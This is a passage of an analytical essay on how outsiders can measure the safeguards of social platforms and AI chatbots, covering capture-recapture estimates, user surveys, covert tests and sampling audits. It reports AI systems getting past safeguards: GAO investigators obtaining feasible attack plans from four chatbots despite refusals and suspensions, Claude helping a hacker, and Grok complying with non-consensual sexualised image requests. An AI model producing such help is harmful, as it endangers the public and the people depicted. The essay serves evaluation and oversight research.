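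The study also measured what happened to the uploaders. YouTube removed the videos of 60% of them but left their accounts live, and it deleted the accounts of another 38%. The remaining 2% still had their videos up. This result is unusually solid for an outside search because YouTube itself had decided that the removed videos were forbidden. The conclusion that a removal often did not lead to a ban therefore doesn't depend on how many violations the search missed. The main limitation is that the Project followed each video for only three days, so YouTube may have closed some of the accounts later.

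The 2% also suggests that YouTube eventually removed nearly everything the Project found. The study is therefore better evidence of slow removal and repeated uploads than of videos that YouTube never noticed. Hany Farid, the computer scientist who led the research, acknowledged progress by YouTube's owner in Scientific American's *Social Media's Stepped-Up Crackdown on Terrorists Still Falls Short*, saying "Clearly Google is doing something". Google did not respond to the magazine's interview requests. It said on an industry group's website that its software had identified 98% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism, which is another proactive rate.

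### How much a find can refute

One surviving video disproves a company's claim that it removes all ISIS videos, but a claim to remove 99% is much harder to refute. In early 2018 Facebook reported removing 1.9 million pieces of ISIS and al-Qaeda content. If that had been 99% of all such content its users posted, about 19,000 pieces would still have been online, and a few researchers could easily have found hundreds of them. To show that the true share was lower, they would have needed an estimate of the total posted.

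Amr Al Azm, one of the researchers behind the petition, asked why a giant company could not do what a small group had done with simple searches. It's a good question about Facebook's effort, since violations that are so easy to find suggest that it neglected an obvious precaution. But they don't show what share of all violations Facebook caught, because people searching from outside see only the ones it missed.

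Content blocked at upload is the most important thing that public searches miss. The Project counted 1,348 uploads that reached YouTube's public pages. Those would be 1% of all attempts if YouTube had also blocked about 133,000 uploads of the same videos, and 100% if it had blocked none, but the study's results would be the same in both cases. The Project's program searched every 20 minutes, so it could also miss a video that YouTube deleted before the next search. Anyone who treats the videos it found as a sample of all attempts will therefore underestimate YouTube's catch rate.

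Other gaps can push the estimate of YouTube's performance up. Uploaders can mark a YouTube video as "unlisted", so only people with the link can open it. Rita Katz, who runs a group that tracks terrorist networks, told Scientific American that terrorists often did this. The Project could not find those videos, or copies of its 229 videos if the copies' titles and descriptions contained none of the keywords. If YouTube also missed these videos more often than the rest, it would have performed better on the videos the Project could find than it did overall. The two errors may partly cancel out, but a search alone can't show which is larger.

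### Estimating what neither side found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, they infer that they marked about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, or the two-list estimate when it is used with records.

Suppose that a company acted on 2,000 violations in one month. Without seeing the company's list, outsiders compile their own list of 300 violations from that month, and 60 of them turn out to be on both lists. The company caught 60 of the outsiders' 300, so its estimated catch rate is 20%. If 2,000 violations are 20% of the total, the total is about 10,000. In general:

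estimated total = company's list × outsiders' list ÷ number on both = 2,000 × 300 ÷ 60 = 10,000

The company found 2,000 of these 10,000 violations and the outsiders found another 240, which leaves about 7,760 that neither found. The estimate is imprecise because only 60 violations appear on both lists. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 16% to 25%, which corresponds to totals from about 12,600 down to 8,000 violations.

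That margin accounts only for chance. The estimate also depends on several conditions, and any of them can fail without the three numbers showing it.

The lists must be independent, meaning the company is equally likely to catch a violation whether or not the outsiders found it. On real platforms, both sides tend to find the obvious cases. Suppose the 10,000 violations in the example are just the blatant ones, and another 30,000 are so well disguised that neither side recognises them. The lists and their overlap would be unchanged, but the true catch rate would be 5%. Outsiders can reduce this problem by searching differently from the company, for instance in other languages or with tips from victims.

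Blocking at upload causes the opposite error, because outsiders can't find violations that were never published. If the company had blocked 1,000 of the 2,000 violations on its list at upload, the expected overlap would fall from 60 to about 33, and the estimated catch rate would be 11% instead of the true 20%. The company could avoid this by leaving upload blocks off its list, but the estimate would then cover only published violations.

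The company must also finalize its list before it learns what the outsiders found. If they report all 300 items and the company then deletes the 240 it had missed, the overlap becomes 300 and the catch rate looks like 100%. A company that can guess the outsiders' search terms can distort the rate in a similar way without seeing their list. Meta has reportedly cleaned up the results of searches that regulators run.

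Both lists have to cover the same violations over the same period. In the Facebook study, some users may have deleted their own profiles, and an outsider who sees only that a profile is gone would wrongly count it in the overlap. Over five months, users also post new violations and delete old ones, so a shorter period is safer.

The company and the outsiders need to use the same definition of a violation. Suppose the outsiders find 300 items they count as violations, and the company removed 60 of them. If the company's rules allow 100 of the items it left up, it was right to leave them, and its catch rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, instead of 20%. A company that disagrees with an outside estimate will probably object first that its rules allow some of the items, and a reviewer who doesn't know which ones it removed can settle that.

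Finally, someone must correctly match the company's list with the outsiders' list. If the two lists record the same post under different identifiers, it looks like two separate violations. Someone must also decide how to count the re-uploaded ISIS videos, since twelve copies of one video could count as one violation or twelve.

| What goes wrong in the example | Items on both lists | Estimated catch rate | True catch rate |
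|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| Neither side recognises another 30,000 violations | 60 | 20% | 5% |
| The company blocks half of its 2,000 at upload | 33 | 11% | 20% |
| The company deletes everything the outsiders report | 300 | 100% | 20% |
| The rules allow 100 of the outsiders' items | 60 | 20% | 30% |
| The researchers overlook 20 matches | 40 | 13% | 20% |

The Facebook study provides roughly half of what such an estimate requires. The researchers listed 317 profiles with terrorist symbols and then checked how many disappeared, which gave them a rough catch rate of 38% for profiles that had survived until the summer. To estimate the total, they would also have needed Facebook's list of the profiles it removed for terrorism in the same period.

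### Asking the users

A public search can't find harassment in private messages, but recipients can describe it, so surveys are a second way to measure what a company missed. One of the most detailed was an internal Instagram survey, which became public through Arturo Béjar, a former consultant, and through lawsuits.

The survey ran in the summer of 2021 and covered about 238,000 users. According to the internal presentation, Instagram (2021) asked each respondent about five problems, chosen at random from a list of 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. Without the second option, people who wanted to report an old experience might have placed it in the last week.

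The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* reports that 13% of users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Béjar had earlier given Zuckerberg a higher figure, 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15. In *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, which he gave to the US Senate, Béjar explains that this was a percentage of only those who had reported at least one bad experience. The presentation puts that group at 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 24.4% of 54.1% is about 13%, which matches the corrected figure.

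Meta's published prevalence is far lower than this. It put hate speech at 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, but in another internal survey 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination, according to a complaint by 33 American states that Social Media Today quotes. The states presented this as evidence that Meta had misled the public. However, much of the gap could arise because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey result is a share of people. If one view in 1,000 is of hate speech and those views are spread evenly, a person who sees 214 posts in a week has a 19% chance of seeing at least one hateful post. Both figures could then be accurate, although the survey's is much closer to what most people would want to know.

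Different definitions could explain the rest. Meta spokesman Andy Stone objected that the survey did not precisely define an unwanted advance. In a deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was asked about a finding that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity. He called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic," according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026).

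The objection is partly right. A message can be unwelcome without breaking any rule, so 13% is not the share of young users who experienced a violation. Béjar made the same point to Zuckerberg, but he saw it as a flaw in the rules. His 16-year-old daughter had posted a video about cars, and someone told her to "get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her but was, in his words, "far from being policy violating". He asked Meta to find out what percentage of the content users experience as harassment violates its policies. That percentage is needed to estimate a catch rate from the survey.

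Definitions can't explain everything, though. Of the respondents who had received unwanted advances in the last week, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages or chat. A direct message usually has one viewer, so even many abusive ones would hardly change the percentage of all views that involve violations. User reports also miss most of these experiences. Béjar told Zuckerberg that only 1% of users who had a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down in 2% of the reported cases. That would be one removal for every 5,000 users with a bad experience.

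The survey also has ordinary weaknesses. Instagram knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who reached the last question, and those who stopped earlier may have had different experiences. People also forget and misremember. An outside group could reduce the dispute over definitions by describing specific forbidden acts in its questions, and could recruit respondents through a polling company without Meta's help. It would still need to see some of the messages to learn whether the acts broke Meta's rules.

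The gap between the surveys and the published statistics later came up in court. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (OPB, 2026) reports that in August 2026, in a case brought by several states, Béjar testified that young users had harmful experiences much more often than Meta acknowledged. Meta settled during the trial and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will get access to Meta's raw data, but that the auditor's reports will probably stay confidential. Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that harm must be "independently measured" and that the measurement must include what young people say they experience. A public survey would meet both demands even if the auditor's findings were never published.

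### AI misuse that outsiders found first

Nobody outside the company can search conversations with an AI model, which are private like direct messages. A survey would help less than it did on Instagram, because a teenager who receives an unwanted advance is a victim and may be willing to talk about it, while a person who persuades a chatbot to help with a cyberattack has good reason to hide it. The victims of that attack usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

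Outsiders therefore depend on traces that misuse leaves elsewhere. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025, the city's police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI responded that the model had given him information already available online and had warned him against illegal activity. The police had found a case that OpenAI had not made public, but it counts as a failure of the safeguards only if the model should have refused questions that it answered.

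Security companies find traces of misuse in criminals' software. In April 2025 the American company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write a different advertising message for each website it spammed. The program had reached at least 80,000 websites since September 2024. OpenAI disabled the program's access key after SentinelOne shared its findings. An access key is unusually good evidence because it connects the misuse to a particular developer and even to one account.

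Criminals also leave their records exposed. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, had come across a hacker's conversations with Claude while looking through publicly available evidence of attacks. The hacker had used the model to help break into Mexican government agencies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data. Anthropic investigated the report and banned the accounts involved. Outsiders almost never get to read such conversations, but in this case they could, and could see that Claude had helped.

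These cases prove that some misuse got through, but public reports don't show when the developer noticed it. For example, OpenAI banned the account of the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the shooting, but the public learned of the ban only afterwards. To count a case as missed, an outsider has to know whether the developer had already flagged the account, and that information is usually only in the developer's logs.

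Chatbot conversations are usually private, but those with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, were an exception. Around the turn of 2026, users asked it in public posts to undress people in photographs, and it replied with images that journalists and researchers could also see. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made and estimated that it had produced some 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. This gave a measure of scale, which the Las Vegas and Mexican cases could not provide. It did not give a catch rate, because the sample did not include requests that Grok had refused.

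For private conversations, the two-list estimate could work if developers cooperated. Suppose security firms documented 20 hacking campaigns that used one model, and the developer found in its logs that it had already banned the accounts behind 5 of them. The estimated catch rate would be 25% (95% confidence interval: about 11% to 47%). The firms would have to give the developer enough detail to identify the accounts, and someone other than the developer would have to check the dates of the bans. Even then, the 20 campaigns would overrepresent careless criminals who left keys in their software or conversations on open servers. If developers also catch careless criminals more easily, the true catch rate would be lower than the estimate.

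## Covert tests by people posing as ordinary users

In a covert test, someone poses as an ordinary user without the company's knowledge, asks a chatbot for something that the usage policy forbids and records what happens. Shops check on their staff in the same way, through mystery shopping. Outsiders can run these tests by opening an account, although they cannot read other people's conversations. Unlike people who search public posts, covert testers also see the requests that the safeguards stopped, so they can calculate what share got through.

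Developers know about most other tests of their safeguards. In red teaming, testers imitate an adversary's attack. The practice comes from cybersecurity, according to the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests that anyone can send to several models and score in the same way. In a bug bounty, a developer pays people who report flaws. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single jailbreak to get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the company's forbidden questions on biology and chemistry.

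| Method | Does the developer know? | Who picks the cases? | System under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert test | No | The tester | The public product with its usual safeguards |
| Invited red teaming | Yes, in advance | The tester, often within agreed limits | Usually a version that the developer supplies |
| Benchmark | Often, and it may know the questions | The benchmark's creator | Often the model without the product's filters |
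| Bug bounty | Yes | The developer, by deciding which flaws earn a reward | The public product or a special test version |

A covert tester can find out whether the developer bans the account, and how quickly. An invited tester can't learn this, because a developer has no reason to ban testers it invited. However, SecureBio was able to examine GPT-6.2 Astra's layers of protection separately, which a covert tester can't do.

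### Four platforms, four attack plans

In spring 2026 GAO ran a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO selected the four platforms based on usage statistics and chose two scenarios after talking to experts. The user wanted to kill many people with a homemade bomb in one scenario and to cause economic damage by attacking the electrical grid in the other. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once.

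In all four cases, the investigators obtained a plan that GAO judged feasible in less than 12 hours. Their requests triggered safeguards every time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the summary it released on November 18. The platforms' responses included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but the investigators always got past these measures.

Such a test could even improve a developer's statistics. If Anthropic banned any of GAO's accounts that spring, those bans are among the 11.4 million it reported for the first half of 2026. They would look like successful enforcement, even though the person behind the accounts obtained an attack plan.

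GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of the locations and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one expert was the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. The checks also found mistakes, and Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place. "Feasible" is therefore an expert judgement about plans that contained errors, and nobody can test it by carrying out an attack. This judgement is still much better evidence than a tester's impression that an answer looks dangerous, which is all that many published jailbreaks offer.

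GAO also found that the information was not new, a point similar to one OpenAI had made about the Las Vegas explosion. But the platforms had combined existing material into a plan within hours, rather than the weeks or months GAO says it would otherwise take. Whether the information was already public affects how much harm a failure adds, but not whether the safeguards enforced the policy, because a rule against helping to plan an attack covers public information too. To measure the added harm, researchers could give one group a chatbot and another only a search engine, set both the same task and compare how long they take.

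The companies mostly answered that they were still improving their products. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but, according to Mascaro, said it could not verify GAO's findings.

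Anthropic could not check GAO's findings from the public report, which is the position outsiders are usually in. GAO had removed specific results and model details to prevent misuse, and it did not disclose which platform had produced which plan. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. To check them fully, a developer needs account names or exact times so it can find the conversations in its logs. Testers can reasonably provide these once the test has ended, although they can't use the same accounts again.

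Google's objection is fair, and it will apply to any covert test that takes seven months to publish. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only the day before GAO's report came out. But newer models aren't necessarily better protected. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, and GAO would have to repeat the test to find out whether the improvements worked.

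### What four out of four can show

Because all four platforms failed, GAO's result refutes any claim that the safeguards on any one of them always prevent this kind of help, even though GAO didn't match platforms with plans. Readers can't rank the platforms without that information. Even with it, one test per platform would be too few for a ranking, and two platforms faced a different task from the other two.

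The result is very weak evidence of how often safeguards fail. Even in a random sample of similar attempts, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 40% and 100%. The tests were not a random sample, because professional investigators worked on each platform for up to 12 hours, and most people who ask a chatbot a forbidden question are less skilled and give up sooner.

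Persistence also makes the result compatible with the high block rates that developers publish. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests, and a tester needs only one to get through and sends 300 over 12 hours, or about one every two and a half minutes. If the requests are independent, the tester has a 95% chance of success, and the chance that four such testers all succeed is 82%.

If a filter stopped 99.9% of requests, the same tester would succeed only 26% of the time, and four testers would all succeed about once in 220 trials. A covert tester who reports how many requests it took can cast doubt on some very high block rates. These calculations are rough, partly because a complete plan takes more than one answer. Still, readers could judge a claimed percentage better from the number of requests than from the number of hours.

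### Decoy children on Facebook and Instagram

Investigators had used covert accounts on social media before, including in a case about whether Meta's safety claims were true. In 2023 the New Mexico Department of Justice created profiles of fictitious children. One posed as a 13-year-old and almost immediately received a flood of images, messages and solicitations from adults, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike GAO's accounts, these decoys didn't have to ask for anything forbidden. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* reports that decoys aged 14 and younger got sexually explicit images and posts even when they had shown no interest in them.

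The investigators also monitored Meta's responses after bringing the behaviour to its attention, according to North State Journal's *Undercover investigation of Meta heads to first stand-alone trial in New Mexico* (2026). This is valuable because outsiders rarely know both when a company learned of a violation and what it did about it. In May 2024 police arrested three men who had allegedly solicited the decoys for sex. Two of them were at a motel where, according to Duffy's *Jury finds Meta liable in case over child sexual exploitation*, they allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl.

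New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta for misleading the public about these dangers. At the trial in early 2026, the state's lawyer showed jurors slides of what Meta had said next to slides of what it knew. For example, *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators* (Feiner, 2026) reports that executives had said children under 13 were not allowed on the platforms, but had estimated that Instagram had 4 million accounts belonging to children under that age. Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, replied that the company disclosed that it could not catch every violation.

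Huff also said that Meta removes the "vast, vast majority" of bad content such as child exploitation, according to the Albuquerque Journal. The claim includes no number, and the decoys could not test it because the investigators had no way to count what Meta had already removed.

On March 24, 2026, the jury found Meta liable on all counts and ordered it to pay $375 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* quotes juror Linda Payton as saying that the jury chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation and compromised on the estimated number of teenagers affected. The total implies 75,000 violations, which reflects that compromise and is not an estimate of how many children met a predator. Jurors had also seen Meta's internal correspondence and heard from its executives and former employees, so the verdict doesn't show whether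 the decoys alone would have convinced them.

In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to introduce protections for children in New Mexico, including stronger age checks and limits on AI chatbots. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal and has no deadline for introducing the protections. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) covers a $25 billion order in a separate privacy case.

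Meta called the investigation "ethically compromised". Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the state had used pictures of real children without consent. He also objected to the state's use of "aged" accounts, which have existed for some time and so look more genuine. He said such accounts are often hacked accounts that criminals resell, and that they taint the evidence because they have "real histories that behave in particular ways". A spokeswoman for the New Mexico Department of Justice told Feiner that Meta was smearing law enforcement officials to deflect attention from the findings. Torrez also called the criticism a distraction.

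The objection about the pictures is serious, but it concerns how those children were treated and has little to do with whether the findings are true. The accounts' histories could affect the findings, because Facebook and Instagram choose what to show partly from an account's past activity. Explicit posts in a decoy's feed might reflect a previous owner's interests, but those interests hardly explain why an adult would write to a supposed 12-year-old and then travel to a motel to meet her. The aged accounts therefore weaken the evidence about what Meta recommends to children more than the evidence about who can contact them. Investigators could have avoided the dispute by creating new accounts and giving them a documented history.

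Decoys also cannot show how often real children have these experiences, because an investigator who answers every stranger will attract more solicitations than a cautious teenager. The Instagram survey is better evidence of frequency, despite its loose definitions.

### Checking whether an announced protection works

A covert test can be more conclusive when a company has announced exactly what a safeguard is supposed to do. In September 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically limit who can contact teenagers and what they see. A year later Arturo Béjar, the former Instagram consultant, tested the protections with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, and several campaign groups. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers and adults and tried 47 safety features. They rated 8 as fully working and 9 as useful but limited, and found that the other 30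 either did not work or no longer existed. Reuters confirmed some of the findings with its own tests.

Meta replied that the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens" and misstated how the tools work. It added that teenagers with these accounts saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. This could be true even if 30 features were defective, because a few important features could account for most of the benefit. The researchers gave every feature equal weight, so a minor reminder counted as much as a limit on messages from strangers. But Meta's reply doesn't refute the individual failures. If Meta advertises a tool that blocks certain searches, and a teenager's account can still make them, the description of that tool is wrong even if teenagers see less sensitive content on average.

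Reuters reporters used a similar approach on Grok. In mid-January 2026, after a wave of images in which Grok undressed people, its maker, then called xAI, announced new limits on sexualised pictures of real people. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put them in sexualised or humiliating scenes, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and, later that month, with 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

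Reuters could not tell whether the fall from 82% to 67% between the rounds came from a change at xAI, such as tighter safeguards. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The tests also cover only part of the announcement. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped posting such images, while the separate chatbot continued to make them for the reporters. A claim that "Grok" has new limits can therefore be true of only one of the products.

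The reporters did avoid one of the problems in New Mexico. Everyone in the photographs was an adult colleague who had agreed to take part, so the reporters could test how Grok responds to a lack of consent without harming anyone who had refused it.

### A test that could estimate a rate

Covert tests of shops have produced meaningful rates for decades. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, repeatedly sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to buy video games that the industry rates for ages 17 and over. In 2000, 85% succeeded, and by 2013 only 13% did. The percentages are comparable because similar teenagers attempted a similar purchase in many shops, and the Commission counted every refusal.

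A covert test of a chatbot could follow the same principle. Suppose a usage policy has one section on weapons and one on fraud. The testers write 100 forbidden tasks for each section, and specialists confirm that every task breaks the developer's rule as written.

The testers also write a similar but harmless task for each forbidden one. If the forbidden task is to write an email that impersonates a bank, the harmless one might be to write a bank's genuine warning about such emails. Results on the harmless tasks show how much harmless use the developer blocks to achieve its block rate.

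Each task and each twin gets its own account, which makes 400 accounts. Some are new and free, some belong to paying subscribers, and some have several months of ordinary use. The testers also vary the language and the user's apparent occupation. A reviewer may be more suspicious of an hour-old account than of an older one, so results from a single kind of account could be misleading. The testers build the account histories themselves and assign tasks to accounts at random. Otherwise the hardest tasks might all go to the newest accounts, and nobody could tell whether the difficulty of the tasks or the age of the accounts had caused the refusals.

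A script fixes the first request and the follow-up messages in advance. The conversation ends when the model gives a complete answer, when the developer bans the account, or after ten messages. If testers can carry on until something works, the results will depend on their persistence as well as on the safeguards. They could run a separate trial in which skilled people improvise, as GAO's investigators could, for up to 12 hours, if they report every failed attempt and keep the results separate from the scripted test's.

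Specialists then grade the answers without knowing which product gave them, when, or whether the developer later banned the account. Two people grade each answer against written criteria, and the testers publish how often they disagreed. The graders must be able to recognise an answer that sounds dangerous but would not work. GAO needed surveillance and a bomb squad commander to assess four plans, and no tester could afford that for 200, so in most tests the graders will have to judge from the text alone.

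The testers keep all the accounts open for 30 days and use them only for harmless questions, while they record every warning and ban. They might get these results:

| Result | 200 forbidden tasks | 200 harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 24 (12%) | 170 (85%) |
| No complete answer | 176 (88%) | 30 (15%) |
| Account banned within 1 day | 14 (7%) | 0 |
| Account banned within 7 days | 31 (16%) | 1 (0.5%) |
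| Account banned within 30 days | 49 (25%) | 2 (1%) |

In this example, the safeguards stopped 88% of the forbidden tasks before the user had a complete answer. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% that succeeded is about 8% to 17%, which a larger test would narrow. Suppose the developer later banned 9 of the 24 users who got a complete answer. It could then report a catch rate of 92.5%, because it acted on 185 of the 200 tasks, while the testers could report that 88% of the tasks failed. But a ban may come too late if the user has already copied a dangerous recipe.

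The testers should not report an average time to ban for only the accounts that the developer banned. More than three-quarters of the accounts in the forbidden group were still open after 30 days, and leaving them out would make enforcement look much faster than it was. Reporting the shares of accounts banned within 1, 7 and 30 days avoids this problem. Because each account made only one forbidden request, these shares are little guide to how the developer treats people who keep asking. The testers would need another group of accounts to measure that.

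Even a well-run test estimates a rate only for its own tasks. Suppose that 2 of the 24 successes were about weapons and 22 about fraud, so the safeguards stopped 98% of the weapons tasks and 78% of the fraud tasks. The overall figure is 88% because the testers wrote equal numbers of each. If 90% of real users' forbidden requests are about fraud and the rest are about weapons, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 98%, or 80%. Only the developer can estimate that mix, from its own records. Until it does, the testers should publish the two rates separately so that readers concerned about weapons can use the 98% figure.

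Testers should test competing products in the same week and repeat the whole test every few months. Some tasks should stay the same so that the results are comparable, but others should be new in case the developer has trained its filters on the old ones. If the developer recognises the testers' accounts, it can treat them differently from everyone else's, and the results will no longer reflect what ordinary users experience.

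The testers should deposit the tasks, scripts and grading criteria with an independent body before they start. Otherwise they could run ten tests and publish only the most alarming one, and the developer would be right to distrust the result.

### Testers who have to break the rules

Every forbidden request in a covert test violates the usage policy, even if the tester never intends to use the answer. The developer can close the account before the test ends, and may not know or care that the user is a researcher. In early 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published evidence that the image generator Midjourney reproduced characters from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen during the work and again when he opened new accounts.

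Researchers have lost access to social media in a similar way. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising on its platform. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the Commission replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers belonged to Cybersecurity for Democracy, the group that later helped test Instagram's Teen Accounts.

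American testers also used to worry about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but that risk has fallen. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination would not commit a crime under the act merely by breaking the sites' terms. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy concerns security flaws, and a chatbot writing a fraudulent email may not count as one. A company can also still ban testers or sue them for breach of contract.

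American law forbids making or possessing sexual images of children, and it has no general exception for people who test AI models. A covert tester therefore cannot lawfully measure how often a model would produce them, although this is among the most serious kinds of misuse. To address the same problem, the British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised testers, including child-protection organisations, examine models for this purpose. Authorisation would make the tests lawful, but the developer would probably know about them.

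In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and more than twenty co-authors made the best-known proposal for protecting other testers. They asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules on reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect these testers from losing their accounts, or at least give them an independent review if they did. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

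Developers have reasons to hesitate to allow covert tests. A criminal whose account they close could claim to have been doing research, and the request alone wouldn't disprove this. Testers may also publish a technique before the developer can fix the flaw, or store dangerous answers carelessly. GAO addressed the last two risks by removing details from its report, but a developer can't assume that every tester will be as careful.

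Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could help decide who counts as a genuine researcher. But if the organisation gives the developer a list of testers in advance, the tests are no longer covert. It could instead keep the list and the test plan sealed, and reveal a name only when a tester appeals against a ban. This would also address the worry about criminals, because nobody could claim protection without having registered before making the requests.

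Some developers have adopted part of the proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover research on the safety of its models. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI testing that its customers can adopt. The most detailed commitment is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter, agreeing not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for their findings, as long as the evaluators respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's disclosure rules.

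That commitment is for evaluators the developer has given access to, so the developer knows who they are. A reporter running a covert test has to open an ordinary account under an invented name, so they can't count on the commitment.

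## Sampling the developer's own records

A covert test measures only how safeguards respond to requests the testers wrote, so someone has to examine real conversations in the developer's logs to find out how the safeguards respond to real users. In a sampling audit, an outsider reviews a random sample of those records to estimate a rate with a stated margin of error. For a claim about blocking misuse, the most useful rate is the catch rate, the share of all violations that the developer acted on.

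Auditors can easily check the conversations that a filter flagged, because there are relatively few and many are real violations. The unflagged conversations, which include any violations the filter missed, are much harder to check because there may be a thousand times as many and nearly all are harmless.

### One audit, from the log to the estimate

Suppose a developer's users have 10 million conversations in a month. A filter flags 10,000 of them, and the developer blocks all 10,000 and claims to catch 99% of violations.

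The auditors start by defining the population, the exact set of conversations that the estimate will cover. They need a complete list of the month's conversations, which should come from server or billing records because the filter's own log omits any for which the filter was switched off, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

They also decide what counts as a violation, which in this example is a conversation where the user asks for something the usage policy forbids. Sometimes a model refuses such a request and the filter never flags it. The filter then missed a violation that the product as a whole stopped, so auditors should record refusals separately and state whether they are rating the filter or the whole product. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model in this example never refuses.

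Next, the auditors select conversations to read. A single random sample of 3,500 would contain only three or four flagged conversations, so they draw 500 from the flagged group and 3,000 from the unflagged group. They generate the random numbers themselves, after the developer has handed over the list, so that the developer cannot choose or alter the conversations in the sample.

The auditors shuffle the two samples together and remove the filter's score, any record of a ban and any sign that an answer stopped partway, so that the reviewers label the conversations blind. Reviewers who can see that a conversation was flagged may be inclined to agree with the filter.

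Suppose the reviewers find 400 violations among the 500 flagged conversations and none among the 3,000 unflagged ones. In the sample, 80% of the flagged conversations were violations, so the filter caught about 8,000 violations in total (95% confidence interval: about 7,600 to 8,300).

The auditors then weight the results, because they read one in 20 flagged conversations but only one in 3,330 unflagged ones. Each violation in the flagged sample represents 20, and each one in the unflagged sample would represent 3,330. If the reviewers had found one violation among the 3,000 unflagged conversations, the estimated catch rate would have been 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 3,330), or 71%. Without weighting, it would have been 400 out of 401, or 99.8%.

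With no violations in the unflagged sample, the estimated catch rate is 100%. But finding just one would have lowered the estimate by 29 percentage points, so the auditors need to work out how many violations the unflagged records could contain even though the sample had none.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of unflagged conversations that are violations. The chance that one randomly drawn conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors look for the largest *p* that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time:

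(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and said it was a good approximation for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can be 95% confident only that the risk of a complication is below 3%.

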